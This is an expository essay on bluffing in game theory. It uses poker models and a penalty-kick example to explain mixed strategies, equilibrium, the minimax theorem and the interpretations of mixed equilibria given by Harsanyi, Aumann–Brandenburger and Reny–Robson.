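# Bluffing and deception in game theory: how mixed strategies protect a player from being predicted

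## What the question is, and the game theory needed to answer it

To bluff in poker is to bet on a hand that will win only if the opponent gives up instead of matching the bet. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its founders took an early interest in bluffing because poker is a simple case of a common situation, in which people act on knowledge that they keep from one another. Game theorists can calculate how often a player should bluff. In the two-player games they have solved, a player who bluffs at the calculated rate loses nothing if the opponent learns the rate.

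That result is puzzling, since a bluff looks like a trick, and most tricks fail once the victim knows about them. *The Moral Poker Face*, a paper on the ethics of bluffing, starts from the ordinary view that a bluff is "nothing more than a type of deception". *A Little Game Theory*, a column in the poker magazine Card Player, gives a contrasting example. The pot is $300, one card is still to come, and a player plans to bet $100 if it is one of ten cards she has chosen beforehand. Eight of them are all the cards that would give her the winning hand, and the other two are useless to her, so on average she is bluffing in two of every ten bets. An opponent who matches the bet risks $100 to win $400. Over ten such bets he wins $400 twice and loses $100 eight times, so he breaks even, just as he would by folding. Even if he knows exactly how often she bluffs, he can't do better by choosing one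 response over the other.

One explanation to test is that a bluff is deliberately non-optimal play that makes the opponent's best reply costly. A bluff is the wrong bet if the opponent can see the hand, because a player who bets on a useless card then gives $100 to anyone who matches it. The same bet can still be right as part of her whole strategy when her cards are hidden, because her opponent has to respond to her good and bad hands in the same way. If she never bluffed, he would give up every time she bet, and her eight winning cards would earn her nothing beyond the $300 already in the pot. Once she adds the two bluffs, giving up sometimes costs him money he would have won by matching, and matching costs him $100 whenever she has the winning hand.

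### How a hand of poker goes

Poker has many variants, but the betting follows one pattern. Before the deal, each player pays a fixed stake, the ante, into a common pool, the pot. Each then receives cards, some or all of which only he can see. The first player to act may check, which means staying in the hand without betting, or bet, which means adding money to the pot. Once someone has bet, the next player can fold, which ends his part in the hand and forfeits what he has paid in, or call, by putting in the same amount as the bettor. Real poker also lets him raise, by putting in more, but the simplest models leave this out. If everyone but one player folds, that player takes the pot and need not show his cards. If two or more are still in when the betting ends, they turn their cards over at the showdown, and the best hand takes the pot.

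A player can therefore win by holding the best hand, or with any hand if the others fold. A bluff relies on the others folding. A value bet is a bet with a strong hand, made in the hope of a call, and it looks the same as a bluff to the other players.

In *A Beautiful Math*, the science writer Siegfried (2006) describes a version of poker simple enough to follow by hand. Alice and Bob each ante $5 and receive one card. Black beats red, and two cards of the same colour split the pot. Alice acts first. If she checks, they compare cards for the $10 pot. If she bets, she adds $3, and Bob either folds, which gives her the pot, or calls by adding $3, and they compare cards for $16.

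When Alice bets with a red card, she is bluffing, because if Bob calls, she loses if he holds black and at best splits the pot if he holds red. If Bob could see her card, he would call every bet she made with red. Each of those bets would lose her $3 more than a check when he held black and gain her nothing when he held red. But when her card is hidden, Bob may fold a red card, and Alice then wins a pot she would otherwise have split.

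### The terms, in one small game

Alice and Bob are playing a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so if Alice finishes $8 ahead, Bob finishes $8 behind. Chess is also zero-sum, but both players can see the whole board, which Siegfried compares to playing poker with all the cards face up. Poker adds private information, which one player has and the other doesn't. In Alice and Bob's game, the private information is the colour of a single card.

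A pure strategy is a complete plan that fixes one action for every situation a player may face. "Play aggressively" is too vague to count, but "bet with black, check with red" is a pure strategy because a stand-in could follow it without asking Alice what to do. Alice has four pure strategies, since she can bet or check with each colour, and Bob has four for calling or folding. In *The Endgame in Poker*, Ferguson and Ferguson study a close relative of this game, in which the first player's card is either a sure winner or a sure loser. They name two pure strategies that the player can choose before looking at the card: "honest", which bets only with the winner, and "bluff", which bets with both cards.

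A player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random, with set probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives a simple example, in which a player tosses a coin and follows one plan on heads and another on tails. The probabilities need not be equal. A tennis player also uses a mixed strategy if she rushes the net after each serve with probability one third.

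Two of each player's four plans in the card game are plainly poor. Bob never gains by folding a black card, for instance, and Alice never gains by checking one. That leaves two sensible plans each. Alice's average winnings per hand, if either card is as likely to be black as red, are these:

| | Bob calls with either card | Bob calls with black, folds red |
|---|---|---|
| Alice bets only with black | 75 cents | 0 |
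| Alice bets with either card | 0 | 50 cents |

The 75 cents is Alice's average gain over four equally likely deals. She wins $8 when she has black and Bob has red, since she bets and he calls. She loses her $5 ante when she has red and Bob has black, since she checks. She breaks even on the two deals with matching colours, so her total gain over the four deals is $3.

A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most against an opponent's given strategy. Suppose Alice always follows one plan and Bob knows it. If she bets only with black, his best response is to fold every red card, and her average profit drops to zero. If she bets with either card, his best response is to call every time, and her average profit is again zero.

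Alice does better by mixing her plans. If she bets on everything in three-fifths of hands, chosen at random, and only on black in the rest, she averages 30 cents a hand whichever of his two sensible plans Bob follows. Bob can hold her to that average, whatever she does, by calling with either card two times in five, at random, and otherwise folding his red cards. The value of a two-player zero-sum game is the average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can hold them to. Here it is 30 cents, since Alice can guarantee winning at least that much on average and Bob can guarantee losing no more. The two mixtures form an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player could earn more by changing strategy alone.

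Exploiting an opponent means earning more than the value of the game by responding to a flaw in the opponent's strategy. For example, if Bob notices that Alice never bluffs, he can exploit her by folding all his red cards. He then breaks even in a game whose value to him is a loss of 30 cents a hand.

These definitions rule out one reading of the claim about non-optimal play, that a bluff is a sacrifice a player makes now and recovers later on her good hands. In an equilibrium, every action a player takes, including a bluff, must earn at least as much on average as any other she could have taken with the same cards. Otherwise, her strategy would not be a best response. Against Bob's mixture, for example, Alice loses $2.50 on average with a red card whether she checks or bets. Her bluff is non-optimal only in the other sense, that she would not make it if Bob could see her card.

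### How poker became a mathematical subject

In the early 1920s the French mathematician Émile Borel found best strategies for some special zero-sum games. He suspected that other games might have no value even when the players mix, according to the article *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*. In 1928 the Hungarian mathematician John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value. Both men later wrote about poker, Borel in the chapter "Le jeu de poker" of a 1938 book on games of chance, and von Neumann, with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in a section of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the founding book of the field. Ferguson and Ferguson compare their models in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*. In each model a player's hand is a random number between 0 and 1, and the first player may make one bet of fixed size. If he does not bet, he must fold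 in Borel's model but may check in von Neumann's, which is closer to the real game. In von Neumann's version, as Norman (2012) summarises it, the first player bets his high hands, bluffs with his low hands, and checks those in between.

In 1950, six years after that book, Harold Kuhn of Princeton University reduced the deck to three cards. *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* argues that the only obstacle to treating poker mathematically is the amount of computation, contrary to the opinion that psychological aspects such as bluffing make it impossible. There are 2,598,960 possible five-card hands, too many for anyone to work through in 1950. Kuhn's players draw one card each from a pack numbered 1, 2 and 3, ante one unit, and may bet one unit. There are six possible deals and five ways for the betting to go after each, which makes thirty possible courses of play, few enough for Kuhn to find every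 optimal strategy for both players.

In this game a bluff is a bet with the 1, a card that cannot win a showdown. The optimal strategies include bluffing, although the rules contain nothing about nerve or reading faces and Kuhn adapted them from actual poker without aiming for a neat solution. Later writers turned such results into advice for actual play. Friedman's *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* (1971) treats a common situation in pot-limit poker, where a bet cannot exceed the pot. By Friedman's formula, a player who appears to have a one-in-four chance of holding the better hand should bluff with one in six of the hands that are in fact worse.

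Kuhn's result shows that a player can have reason to bluff without any psychology, but it does not rule out a role for psychology in actual play. Ferguson and Ferguson allow that a player may give away information through "tells", such as mannerisms, hesitation or nervousness, and that he cannot correct for a tell he is unaware of. Their basic model leaves tells out. Knowing a player's tell is different from knowing how often he bluffs. If Alice's hands shake whenever she bets on red, Bob gains because he learns something about the card she is holding. If he knows only that she bets on red three times in five, he still has to decide how to respond to this bet without knowing which card she holds.

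## How mixing protects a player from being predicted

Knowing how often an opponent does something is different from knowing when she will do it, and the difference is easiest to measure in a game without cards. A penalty kick in football is over so quickly that the keeper has to choose a side before he can see where the ball is going. Suppose that he and the kicker each choose left or right, both named from the kicker's point of view, and that she scores with these chances:

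| | Keeper goes left | Keeper goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick left | 50% | 90% |
| Kick right | 80% | 60% |

The kicker wants to maximize the chance of a goal and the keeper wants to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum. She is most likely to score when he goes the wrong way, but her chances also depend on which side she shoots at. She scores more often on the left than on the right when the keeper leaves her chosen side open, and less often when he covers it.

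If a penalty kicker always kicks left and the keeper knows it, he always goes left, and she scores half the time. Always kicking right is a little better, since a keeper who knows it can only reduce her scoring rate to 60%.

Now suppose she kicks left one time in three, at random. Against a keeper who goes left, she scores 50% of the time on a third of her kicks and 80% on the rest, which averages 70%. Against a keeper who goes right, she scores 90% on a third of her kicks and 60% on the rest, which also averages 70%. Even if the keeper knows her proportions, he can't lower her average by going left, going right or switching between them.

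Other proportions do give him something:

| Share of kicks that go left | Scoring if the keeper goes left | Scoring if the keeper goes right | Scoring if the keeper knows the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| One third | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Half | 65% | 75% | 65% |
| All | 50% | 90% | 50% |

To protect herself, the kicker has to make the keeper's two replies equally good, which is not the same as making her kicks as hard to guess as possible. Her kicks are hardest to guess when she kicks left half the time, because the keeper then guesses correctly on half of them whichever way he goes. But if he knows she does this, he will always go left and cut her scoring to 65%. Going left is better for him both when he guesses correctly (she scores 50% rather than 60%) and when he guesses wrong (80% rather than 90%).

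The keeper's safe mixture is to go left half the time. The kicker then scores 70% with left kicks, the average of 50% and 90%, and 70% with right kicks, the average of 80% and 60%. Since she can guarantee 70% and he can hold her to it, the value of the game is 70%, and the two mixtures form an equilibrium. A strategy's exploitability is how far its result falls below the value of the game when the opponent plays a best response. For the kicker, it is 20 percentage points if she always kicks left, 10 if she always kicks right, 5 if she kicks left half the time, and zero if she kicks left one time in three.

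### How to find the probabilities

Let *p* be the share of kicks that go left. If the keeper goes left, the kicker scores 50*p* + 80(1 − *p*), or 80 − 30*p*, percent of the time. If he goes right, she scores 90*p* + 60(1 − *p*), or 60 + 30*p*, percent of the time. A keeper who knows *p* picks the side with the lower figure. As *p* rises, the first figure falls and the second rises, so the lower one is highest where they are equal. Setting 80 − 30*p* equal to 60 + 30*p* gives *p* = 1/3.

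The same calculation on the kicker's side gives *q*, the keeper's share of dives to the left. A left kick scores 90 − 40*q* percent of the time and a right kick scores 60 + 20*q* percent, and these are equal when *q* = 1/2.

Each player's probabilities are therefore the ones that leave the other indifferent. As a result, a player who gets better at something may do it less. Suppose she practises left kicks until she never misses an open left corner, which raises the 90% in the table to 100%. In the new equilibrium she kicks left two times in seven, down from one in three. Leaving the left corner open now hurts the keeper more, so fewer left kicks are enough to make going right as bad for him as going left. Her scoring rate still rises, to just over 71%. If she instead improves her left kicks against a keeper who covers that side, from 50% to 60%, she should kick left more often, two times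 in five. Covering the left now reduces her scoring by less, so it takes more left kicks to keep him indifferent.

*Lecture 14*, notes for a Princeton course (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001), proves the general rule behind this method. The actions that a player mixes in an equilibrium must all be best responses, as Alice's bet and check with a red card were. The reverse also holds in any finite game. If every action in each player's mixture is a best response to the others' strategies, the mixtures form an equilibrium, because no player can gain by changing their own probabilities.

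When players have more than two actions, solving the game also means working out which ones they use. A common method is to guess which actions those are, find the probabilities that make them do equally well, and check that no unused action would do better. Suppose the keeper could also stay in the centre, and the kicker would then score on 85% of left kicks and 80% of right kicks. Against her one-in-three mixture, he would concede nearly 82% of the time by staying put and 70% by going to either side. He therefore never stays in the centre, and the equilibrium is the same as before.

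In a guest lecture at MIT, the former poker professional Matt Hawrilenko used the same method on a small betting game. To find how often one player should call, he looked for the calling rate at which the other player earns as much by bluffing as by giving up.

### The minimax theorem and its limits

If neither player could mix, it would matter a great deal who had to commit first. A kicker who had to announce a side could score at most 60% of the time, by naming the right, while a keeper who had to announce a side could hold her to 80% at best, by naming the left. This 20-point gap is the value of secrecy when the players can only use pure strategies. If they may announce mixtures instead, she scores 70% with best play whichever of them goes first, so the gap disappears.

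Von Neumann's result of 1928, known as the minimax theorem, is that mixing closes this gap in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of pure strategies. Write *u*(*x*, *y*) for the first player's average payoff when she uses the mixture *x* and he uses the mixture *y*. The theorem states that

max over *x* of [min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*)] = min over *y* of [max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*)] = *v*.

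On the left, she chooses her mixture knowing that he will then choose the reply that hurts her most. In the middle, he chooses first and she replies. Both orders give the same number, *v*, the value of the game.

The minimax theorem follows from the fact that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Let *v* be the first player's payoff in an equilibrium of a finite zero-sum game. The second player's mixture is a best response to hers, and he gains only what she loses, so no other strategy of his could push her payoff below *v*. Her mixture is also a best response to his, so no other strategy could earn her more than *v* against it. She can therefore guarantee herself *v*, and he can prevent her from getting more.

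The guarantee is an average, so the kicker will still fail to score on about three kicks in ten. It is also a minimum, and she could often do better with a different strategy. Against a keeper who always goes right, she would score 90% of the time by always kicking left, while her equilibrium mixture would still score 70%. The mixture scores more than 70% against some mistakes, such as staying in the centre, but not when the keeper only gets the balance between left and right wrong. If she has misjudged her scoring chances, the one-in-three mixture may not be the safe one.

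In games that are not zero-sum, an equilibrium mixture may protect nobody. Osborne and Rubinstein give an example that one can picture as two friends choosing between concerts, B and S. Each gets nothing if they go to different ones. If both go to B, the first friend gets 2 and the second gets 1, and if both go to S, these payoffs are reversed. Meeting at B and meeting at S are both equilibria, and in a third each friend goes to his or her own favourite two times in three. The first friend gets 2, 1 or two-thirds on average, depending on the equilibrium, so the game has no single value. Her equilibrium mixture earns her only a third on average if the second friend always goes to S, whereas she could guarantee an average of two-thirds by going to B one time in three. She would do best to announce that she is going to B and let her friend follow, so she has no reason to hide her choice.

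Adding a third player also removes the guarantee, even if gains and losses still add up to zero. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from both of the others pays them $1 each. If all three choose at random with equal chances, they are in equilibrium and break even on average. But two of them could secretly agree to show the same side each round, chosen by a coin toss. Whatever the third player did, she would then differ from them half the time and lose an average of $1 a round. A full poker table has more than two players, so an equilibrium strategy there lacks the guarantee it has in a two-player game.

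### What an opponent may know and what must stay hidden

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can publish her equilibrium probabilities without giving her opponent an advantage. Hawrilenko quotes his friend Jerrod Ankenman, who wrote a book on poker mathematics with Bill Chen, making this point about poker. If Ankenman truly played optimally, he could write down what he would do in every situation and give the paper to his opponent, who still could not beat him. The opponent would learn how Ankenman plays each possible hand, but not which hand he holds or how his random choices come out.

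The kicker does score less often if the keeper learns which side she has picked for the next kick. Suppose she kicks left one time in three, but her run-up always gives the side away. The keeper then covers every kick, so she scores on 50% of her left kicks and 60% of her right kicks, an average of just under 57%. She would do better by always kicking right, which scores 60% even if the keeper knows her plan. Mixing helps only if she can keep each choice hidden until she kicks, and a player who cannot do so may be better off with a pure strategy.

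A kicker can be predictable even if her overall frequencies are correct. If she repeats the sequence left, right, right, she sends exactly a third of her kicks to the left, but a keeper who has spotted the cycle knows every kick in advance and again cuts her scoring rate to just under 57%.

Weaker patterns lower her scoring rate by less. Suppose she never kicks left twice in a row, and after a right kick she chooses either side with equal probability. In the long run, a third of her kicks still go left. A keeper who knows the habit goes right after every left kick, and she scores 60%. After a right kick he goes left, and she scores 65%. Her average is about 63%, nearly seven points below the value of the game. Researchers have looked for habits of this kind in records of real penalties and tennis serves.

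To avoid such losses, she has to make each choice independent of her earlier ones and of anything else the keeper can observe. An imperfect source of randomness is enough. For example, she could glance at the stadium clock and kick left if the second hand is in the first third of the minute. This works as long as the keeper has not discovered the rule, because he can look at the clock too.

A player who looks for patterns in an opponent's play also takes a risk. If the keeper notices that she kicks left half the time and starts going left on every kick, he cuts her scoring to 65%, but she can then switch to the right and score 80%. Hawrilenko describes taking this kind of risk in a poker tournament, when the next player to go out would win nothing and everyone else would win something. The man beside him had left the table for a while to avoid being knocked out, so Hawrilenko assumed he would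 fold almost anything. Hawrilenko bet all his chips with a four and a two, one of the weakest hands in the game. The man said he had known that was coming, called without looking at his cards, and won with a nine and a two.

### Why randomise when both sides earn the same?

If the keeper goes left half the time, the kicker scores on 70% of her kicks whichever side she picks, so she would lose nothing by always kicking right. In equilibrium she kicks left one time in three, but she seems to have no reason to choose that proportion, or even to randomise.

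Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued that mixing conceals a player's choice. A player who lets chance decide does not know beforehand what she will do, so she cannot give it away and her opponent cannot work it out. This is a good reason for a kicker to mix if the keeper may learn something about how she plays. She risks ten points if she chooses to kick right and he finds out, but she risks nothing if she mixes in the proper proportion. If she is certain that he will always stick to his half-and-half mixture, she gains nothing from concealing her choice.

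Osborne and Rubinstein accept that people sometimes randomise deliberately, citing bluffing in poker. They doubt that mixed-strategy equilibrium captures the motive, because people usually randomise to influence what others do. Their best example is a tax authority that audits at random. The authority wants taxpayers to know its audit rate, and it is not indifferent between rates.

A made-up example shows why. A taxpayer owes 10, and an audit costs the authority 4. If it catches him cheating, he pays the 10 and suffers a penalty that is as bad for him as losing another 10 but brings the authority nothing. If both choose at the same time, then in equilibrium the authority audits half the time, the taxpayer cheats 40% of the time, and the authority nets 6 on average. If the authority could announce in advance that it will audit slightly more than half the time, he would stop cheating and it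 would net almost 8 on average.

This objection is strong for audits, which are not zero-sum. The announcement earns the authority almost 2 more, while the taxpayer loses 10 on average with or without it. The objection is weaker for penalty kicks and two-player poker, which are zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, a player who announces her best mixture earns exactly the value of the game, so she gains nothing by making it public and only has to make sure she does not lose if it gets out.

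### Equilibria in which nobody tosses a coin

Other game theorists have tried to explain mixed equilibria without assuming that anyone randomises. The mathematician John Nash suggested reading the probabilities as shares of a population. For example, a third of all kickers might always kick left and the rest always kick right. A keeper who faces a stranger then has the same odds as if every kicker mixed, so Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, treats the two cases as equivalent. But a kicker in such a population is protected only while the keeper doesn't know which way she kicks. Once he knows she always kicks left, he can cut her scoring rate to 50%.

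The population reading can also fail when the population is small. *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* (2011) shows that some mixed equilibria have no counterpart in a finite population of players who meet at random and each use a pure strategy. In two-player games where each player has two actions, a mixed equilibrium has a counterpart exactly when it is neutrally stable, meaning roughly that a few newcomers who play differently would not do better than everyone else.

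The economist John Harsanyi proposed another explanation in 1973, which game theorists call purification. A table of payoffs leaves out small things that matter to the players, such as a slight preference for one side on a given day. Suppose that before each kick the kicker prefers one side by an amount equivalent to at most one percentage point in the chance of scoring, with every amount in either direction equally likely. The keeper has a preference of the same kind, and neither player can see the other's.

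In the equilibrium of this altered game, the keeper goes left about 50.6% of the time. On scoring alone, a left kick is then worth a third of a point less than a right kick, so the kicker goes left only when she leans that way by more than a third of a point, which happens on about 33.4% of her kicks. Neither player randomizes, and each almost always strictly prefers the side they choose. But their choices look random to the other player, with almost the same probabilities as before. As the leanings shrink toward zero, the probability of going left approaches one third for the kicker and one half for the keeper. Harsanyi proved that the mixed equilibria of almost all finite games are limits of equilibria in which players with small private differences use pure strategies.

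Harsanyi's account deals with both parts of the difficulty. People need not randomise, and the proportions come out right because each player's cut-off depends on how the other behaves. The account requires the players' leanings to be private and independent. If the kicker favours one side because of the wind, the keeper can feel the wind too and use it to help predict the kick.

Osborne and Rubinstein criticise a similar idea, in which players base their choice on something that makes no difference to them. They object that people usually have reasons for what they do, so it is hard to believe that an irrelevant factor decides it. Harsanyi's version escapes this objection because the players' leanings do matter to them slightly. Another of their objections applies to both versions. If a manager's decisions depend on his breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could alter how often he makes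 each decision, and other people's expectations of him would then be wrong. They also want anyone who relies on such an account to say what the hidden factors are, and note that economists rarely do.

Harsanyi's proof covers almost all games, but many games with several moves are among the exceptions. In *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024) adapt his method to these games by adding a small independent disturbance to each player's payoff at every point where the game can end. They use the adapted method to work out what a player should conclude after seeing a move she had expected never to see.

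The probabilities may instead describe what one player believes about the other. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), each player chooses a definite action, and the mixture represents the opponent's uncertainty about which one. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that in a two-player game, if both players know the payoffs, know that both of them are rational, and know each other's beliefs, then those beliefs form an equilibrium. Knowing something here means giving it a probability of one.

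The penalty kick shows how the proof works. Suppose the keeper thinks the kicker might go either way. He knows she is rational, so each side must be a best choice for her, given what she believes about him. Both sides can be best for her only if she thinks he will go left half the time. She also thinks he might go either way, so by the same reasoning he must expect her to kick left one time in three. These proportions follow from what the players believe about each other, and neither has to randomise.

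The result rests on a strong assumption, that each player knows what the other thinks. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that this can happen in markets, where a car buyer may know which statistics on customers' bargaining the salesman has seen, although they do not want to make too much of the example. With three or more players, the conditions are stricter. The players' beliefs may differ only because their information differs, and those beliefs must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

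Osborne and Rubinstein object that an equilibrium in beliefs predicts very little. It implies only that each player will choose a best response to his or her beliefs, and for the kicker either side is a best response. Repeated play between the same people raises another problem. A kicker who always goes right may be acting rationally each time, but a keeper who watches her will soon stop expecting a left kick one time in three. The theory describes the uncertainty that protects her but does not explain why it lasts. It lasts only if she remains hard to predict, and the need to conceal her choice gives her a reason to do so.

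Part of the disagreement is about what a strategy is. In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) argues that the usual definition, a plan of action, does not match how game theorists use the word. Mixed strategies are one of the three cases he examines. In his view, a player's equilibrium strategy describes both the plan and the considerations that make it optimal. On that reading, "left one time in three" can be both an instruction to the kicker and what the keeper expects of her, which is why his own mixture makes sense. Rubinstein does not think game theory's purpose is to predict behaviour, so the weak predictions that trouble other readers are less of a problem for him.

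### Putting concealment and uncertainty together

Reny and Robson's *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* (2004) combines the idea of concealment with Harsanyi's. In their model, each player has a private belief about how likely it is that her opponent has found out her mixed strategy, and this belief varies from player to player. The opponent might discover the probabilities she uses, but not the action she will draw from them.

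Even a small chance of discovery can end the kicker's indifference between left and right. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the keeper knows her probabilities and will respond as well as he can. If he doesn't know them, she expects him to go left half the time. She then expects to score 69% of the time by always kicking left, 69.5% by always kicking right, and 69.75% by kicking left half the time. Only kicking left one time in three gives her 70%. She now has a reason to randomise in exactly that proportion, although doing so gains her at most one percentage point here.

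Reny and Robson show that, for almost all two-player games, equilibria of this kind can come arbitrarily close to any mixed equilibrium that meets a technical condition. In these equilibria, almost every player strictly prefers the strategy she uses. They interpret a player's equilibrium mixture as partly her own deliberate randomising and partly her opponent's uncertainty about which randomisation she will use.

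The balance between the two depends on the game. In the concert example, the first friend would be glad if the other found out she was going to B. The more likely she thinks this is, the more reason she has to simply go there, so the mixture could come from the other friend's uncertainty, without anyone tossing a coin.

They find that deliberate randomising has a clear role when the players' best responses form a cycle, as in the penalty kick. If the keeper goes left, the kicker should kick right. But then the keeper should go right, so the kicker should kick left, which gives the keeper a reason to go left again. Alice and Bob's best responses in the card game form the same kind of cycle.

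## The bluff in a game with one bet

Alice and Bob often split the pot in their card game, which makes it hard to see where her profit from bluffing comes from. It is easier to see in a game without ties. Friedman solved this game in *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*, and W. H. Cutler named it Basic Endgame in an unpublished 1976 paper. In this game, Alice holds either a hand certain to win a showdown or one certain to lose it, and only she knows which.

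Each player antes *a* dollars. Alice gets a winning hand with probability *P* and a losing hand otherwise, and both players know *P*. As before, she may check or bet, and if she bets, Bob may fold or call. The bet is now *b* dollars.

Real poker sometimes comes close to this. Ferguson and Ferguson describe a hand of five-card stud, a form of poker in which most cards are dealt face up. Alice is showing a 5, 6, 7 and 8, Bob is showing a 2, a 3 and two kings, and each has one card face down. Alice wins only if her hidden card is a 4 or a 9, which would give her five cards in sequence. Eight of the 44 cards that are not face up are 4s or 9s, so *P* is 2/11.

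With a winning hand Alice should always bet, since a check wins her *a* dollars and a bet wins at least that. She only has to decide whether to check a losing hand (the "honest" plan) or bet it (the "bluff" plan). Her average winnings are:

| | Bob folds to a bet | Bob calls a bet |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | (2*P* − 1)*a* | (2*P* − 1)*a* + *Pb* |
| Bluff | *a* | (2*P* − 1)(*a* + *b*) |

If she is honest and Bob folds whenever she bets, she wins the ante with probability *P* and loses it otherwise, for an average of (2*P* − 1)*a* per hand. If he calls instead, she wins *b* more on each winning hand. If she bets every hand and Bob always folds, she wins *a* each time. If he always calls, they play every hand for *a* + *b*.

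Suppose that the antes are $1, the bet is $2 (the size of the pot) and Alice has a winning hand one time in four. The table becomes:

| | Bob folds to a bet | Bob calls a bet |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | −$0.50 | $0 |
| Bluff | $1.00 | −$1.50 |

With so few winning hands, Alice can expect to lose money against a good opponent, and neither pure strategy keeps the loss as small as possible. If she never bluffs, she loses 50 cents a hand to an opponent who folds whenever she bets. If she bluffs with every losing hand, she loses $1.50 a hand to one who always calls. Bob also does badly if he is predictable. Alice can win $1 a hand if he always folds, and break even if he always calls.

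### How often to bluff and how often to call

As in the penalty kick, each player's probabilities have to leave the other indifferent. When Alice has a losing hand, a check costs her the ante. If Bob folds with probability *φ*, a bet wins her *a* with that probability and otherwise loses her *a* + *b*. Checking and betting are equally good when

*φa* − (1 − *φ*)(*a* + *b*) = −*a*,

which gives *φ* = *b*/(2*a* + *b*). In the example, Bob should fold to half of her bets and call the other half.

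Bob has to reply to a bet without knowing her hand. He risks *b* by calling, to win 2*a* + *b*, the antes plus her bet. If a share *s* of her bets are bluffs, his calls break even when *s*(2*a* + *b*) = (1 − *s*)*b*, so *s* = *b*/(2*a* + 2*b*). In the example, one bet in three should be a bluff.

Alice bets every winning hand, so for each of them she needs *b*/(2*a* + *b*) bluffs. Winning hands are *P*/(1 − *P*) times as common as losing ones, so the probability with which she should bet a losing hand is

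*π* = (*b*/(2*a* + *b*)) × (*P*/(1 − *P*)).

In the example, this is 1/2 × 1/3, or one losing hand in six. This fraction is easy to confuse with the share of her bets that are bluffs, which is one in three. Overall, she bluffs on one deal in eight.

The value of the game is 2*aP*(2*a* + 2*b*)/(2*a* + *b*) − *a*, so Alice loses 25 cents a hand here. The next table shows what happens if she bluffs at other rates.

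| Losing hands that Alice bets | Bob always folds | Bob always calls | Bob knows the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$0.50 | $0 | −$0.50 |
| One in twelve | −$0.375 | −$0.125 | −$0.375 |
| One in six | −$0.25 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| One in three | $0 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| All | $1.00 | −$1.50 | −$1.50 |

Against an opponent who knows her strategy, a player who bluffs twice as often as she should does as badly as one who never bluffs. Always bluffing has an exploitability of $1.25 a hand, five times that of never bluffing.

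Bob's calling rate doesn't depend on *P*, although Alice's bluffing rate does. He calls just often enough that she gains nothing by bluffing instead of checking. She considers bluffing only when she already knows she has a losing hand, so how likely she was to have one doesn't affect her choice.

Poker players call Bob's rate, which is the pot divided by the pot plus the bet, the minimum defense frequency. *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (2019) explains that it is a minimum because Alice can profit by betting all her weak hands if Bob calls any less often. In the example, if he calls only 40% of the time, she can bluff with every losing hand and break even overall, 25 cents a hand better than the value of the game.

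The minimum defense frequency is exactly right for Basic Endgame, but it can be wrong when Bob's hand varies too. The same paper reports results from 100,000 random games with pot-sized bets, for which the formula gives a calling rate of one half. The stronger Alice's likely hands were relative to Bob's, the less often he should have called, and in many of the games his best rate was above one half.

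### Where the profit comes from

Suppose Alice plays 24 hands and the cards fall exactly as the odds predict. She gets six winning hands and 18 losing ones, and she bluffs with three of the losing hands. Her winnings depend on Bob's replies as follows:

| | Bob always folds | Bob calls half the time | Bob always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six winning hands | $6 | $12 | $18 |
| Three bluffs | $3 | −$3 | −$9 |
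| Fifteen checks | −$15 | −$15 | −$15 |
| Total | −$6 | −$6 | −$6 |

If she never bluffed, Bob could fold to every bet. She would then win $6 with her winning hands and lose $18 with the others, for a net loss of $12. Three bluffs cut that loss in half, however Bob responds.

When Bob calls half the time, as he does in equilibrium, half of Alice's bluffs win her $1 and half lose her $3. She loses $1 on average, the same as if she had checked. The whole improvement comes from her winning hands, which average $2 instead of $1 because half the time Bob now puts in another $2 and loses it.

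If Bob folds to every bet, her profit comes from the bluffs. Each bluff wins her $1 where a check would have lost $1, while her winning hands earn only $1 each, as they would if she never bluffed. If he calls every bet, her bluffs lose $6 more than checks would have, but her winning hands bring in $12 more than they would if he folded.

These figures give a precise meaning to the idea that bluffing makes the opponent's best reply costly. Bob's best reply to an honest Alice is to fold whenever she bets, and it wins him 50 cents a hand. When she bluffs with one losing hand in six, his best reply wins him only 25 cents. In general, he loses

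2*a* × *Pb*/(2*a* + *b*),

which is the pot multiplied by the share of all deals on which she bluffs. The reason is plain if he goes on folding, because every bluff then takes a pot that an honest Alice would have given up. Calling doesn't get the money back. Over the 24 hands he would gain $12 by catching her three bluffs and pay out an extra $12 to her six winning hands.

Like the kicker, Bob is indifferent between his options but can't safely choose the same one every time. If he always folded and Alice noticed, she could bluff with all her losing hands and win $1 a hand. He has to call often enough to deter this, and those calls also make her winning hands more profitable.

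### Seeming strong and seeming weak

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave two motives for bluffing, which *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games* (Guazzini and Vilone, 2009) quotes. A player may want to give "a (false) impression of strength in (real) weakness" or "a (false) impression of weakness in (real) strength". People usually mean the first when they talk about bluffing. The second is less obvious, since a player who bets a bad hand appears to be trying to seem strong.

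In Basic Endgame the same bluffs serve both purposes. Alice seems strong when she bets a losing hand and Bob folds. She seems possibly weak when she bets a winning hand and Bob calls because one bet in three is a bluff.

In equilibrium, bluffing to seem strong only breaks even. Compared with a check, a bluff gains her $2 when Bob folds and loses her another $2 when he calls, and he does each half the time. All the profit from bluffing comes from seeming weak, because Bob then calls some of her winning bets. A player who judged her bluffs by their own results would see that half of them failed and that they lost a dollar each on average, and she might well stop bluffing. Bob could then fold whenever she bet, and her winning hands would earn half as much.

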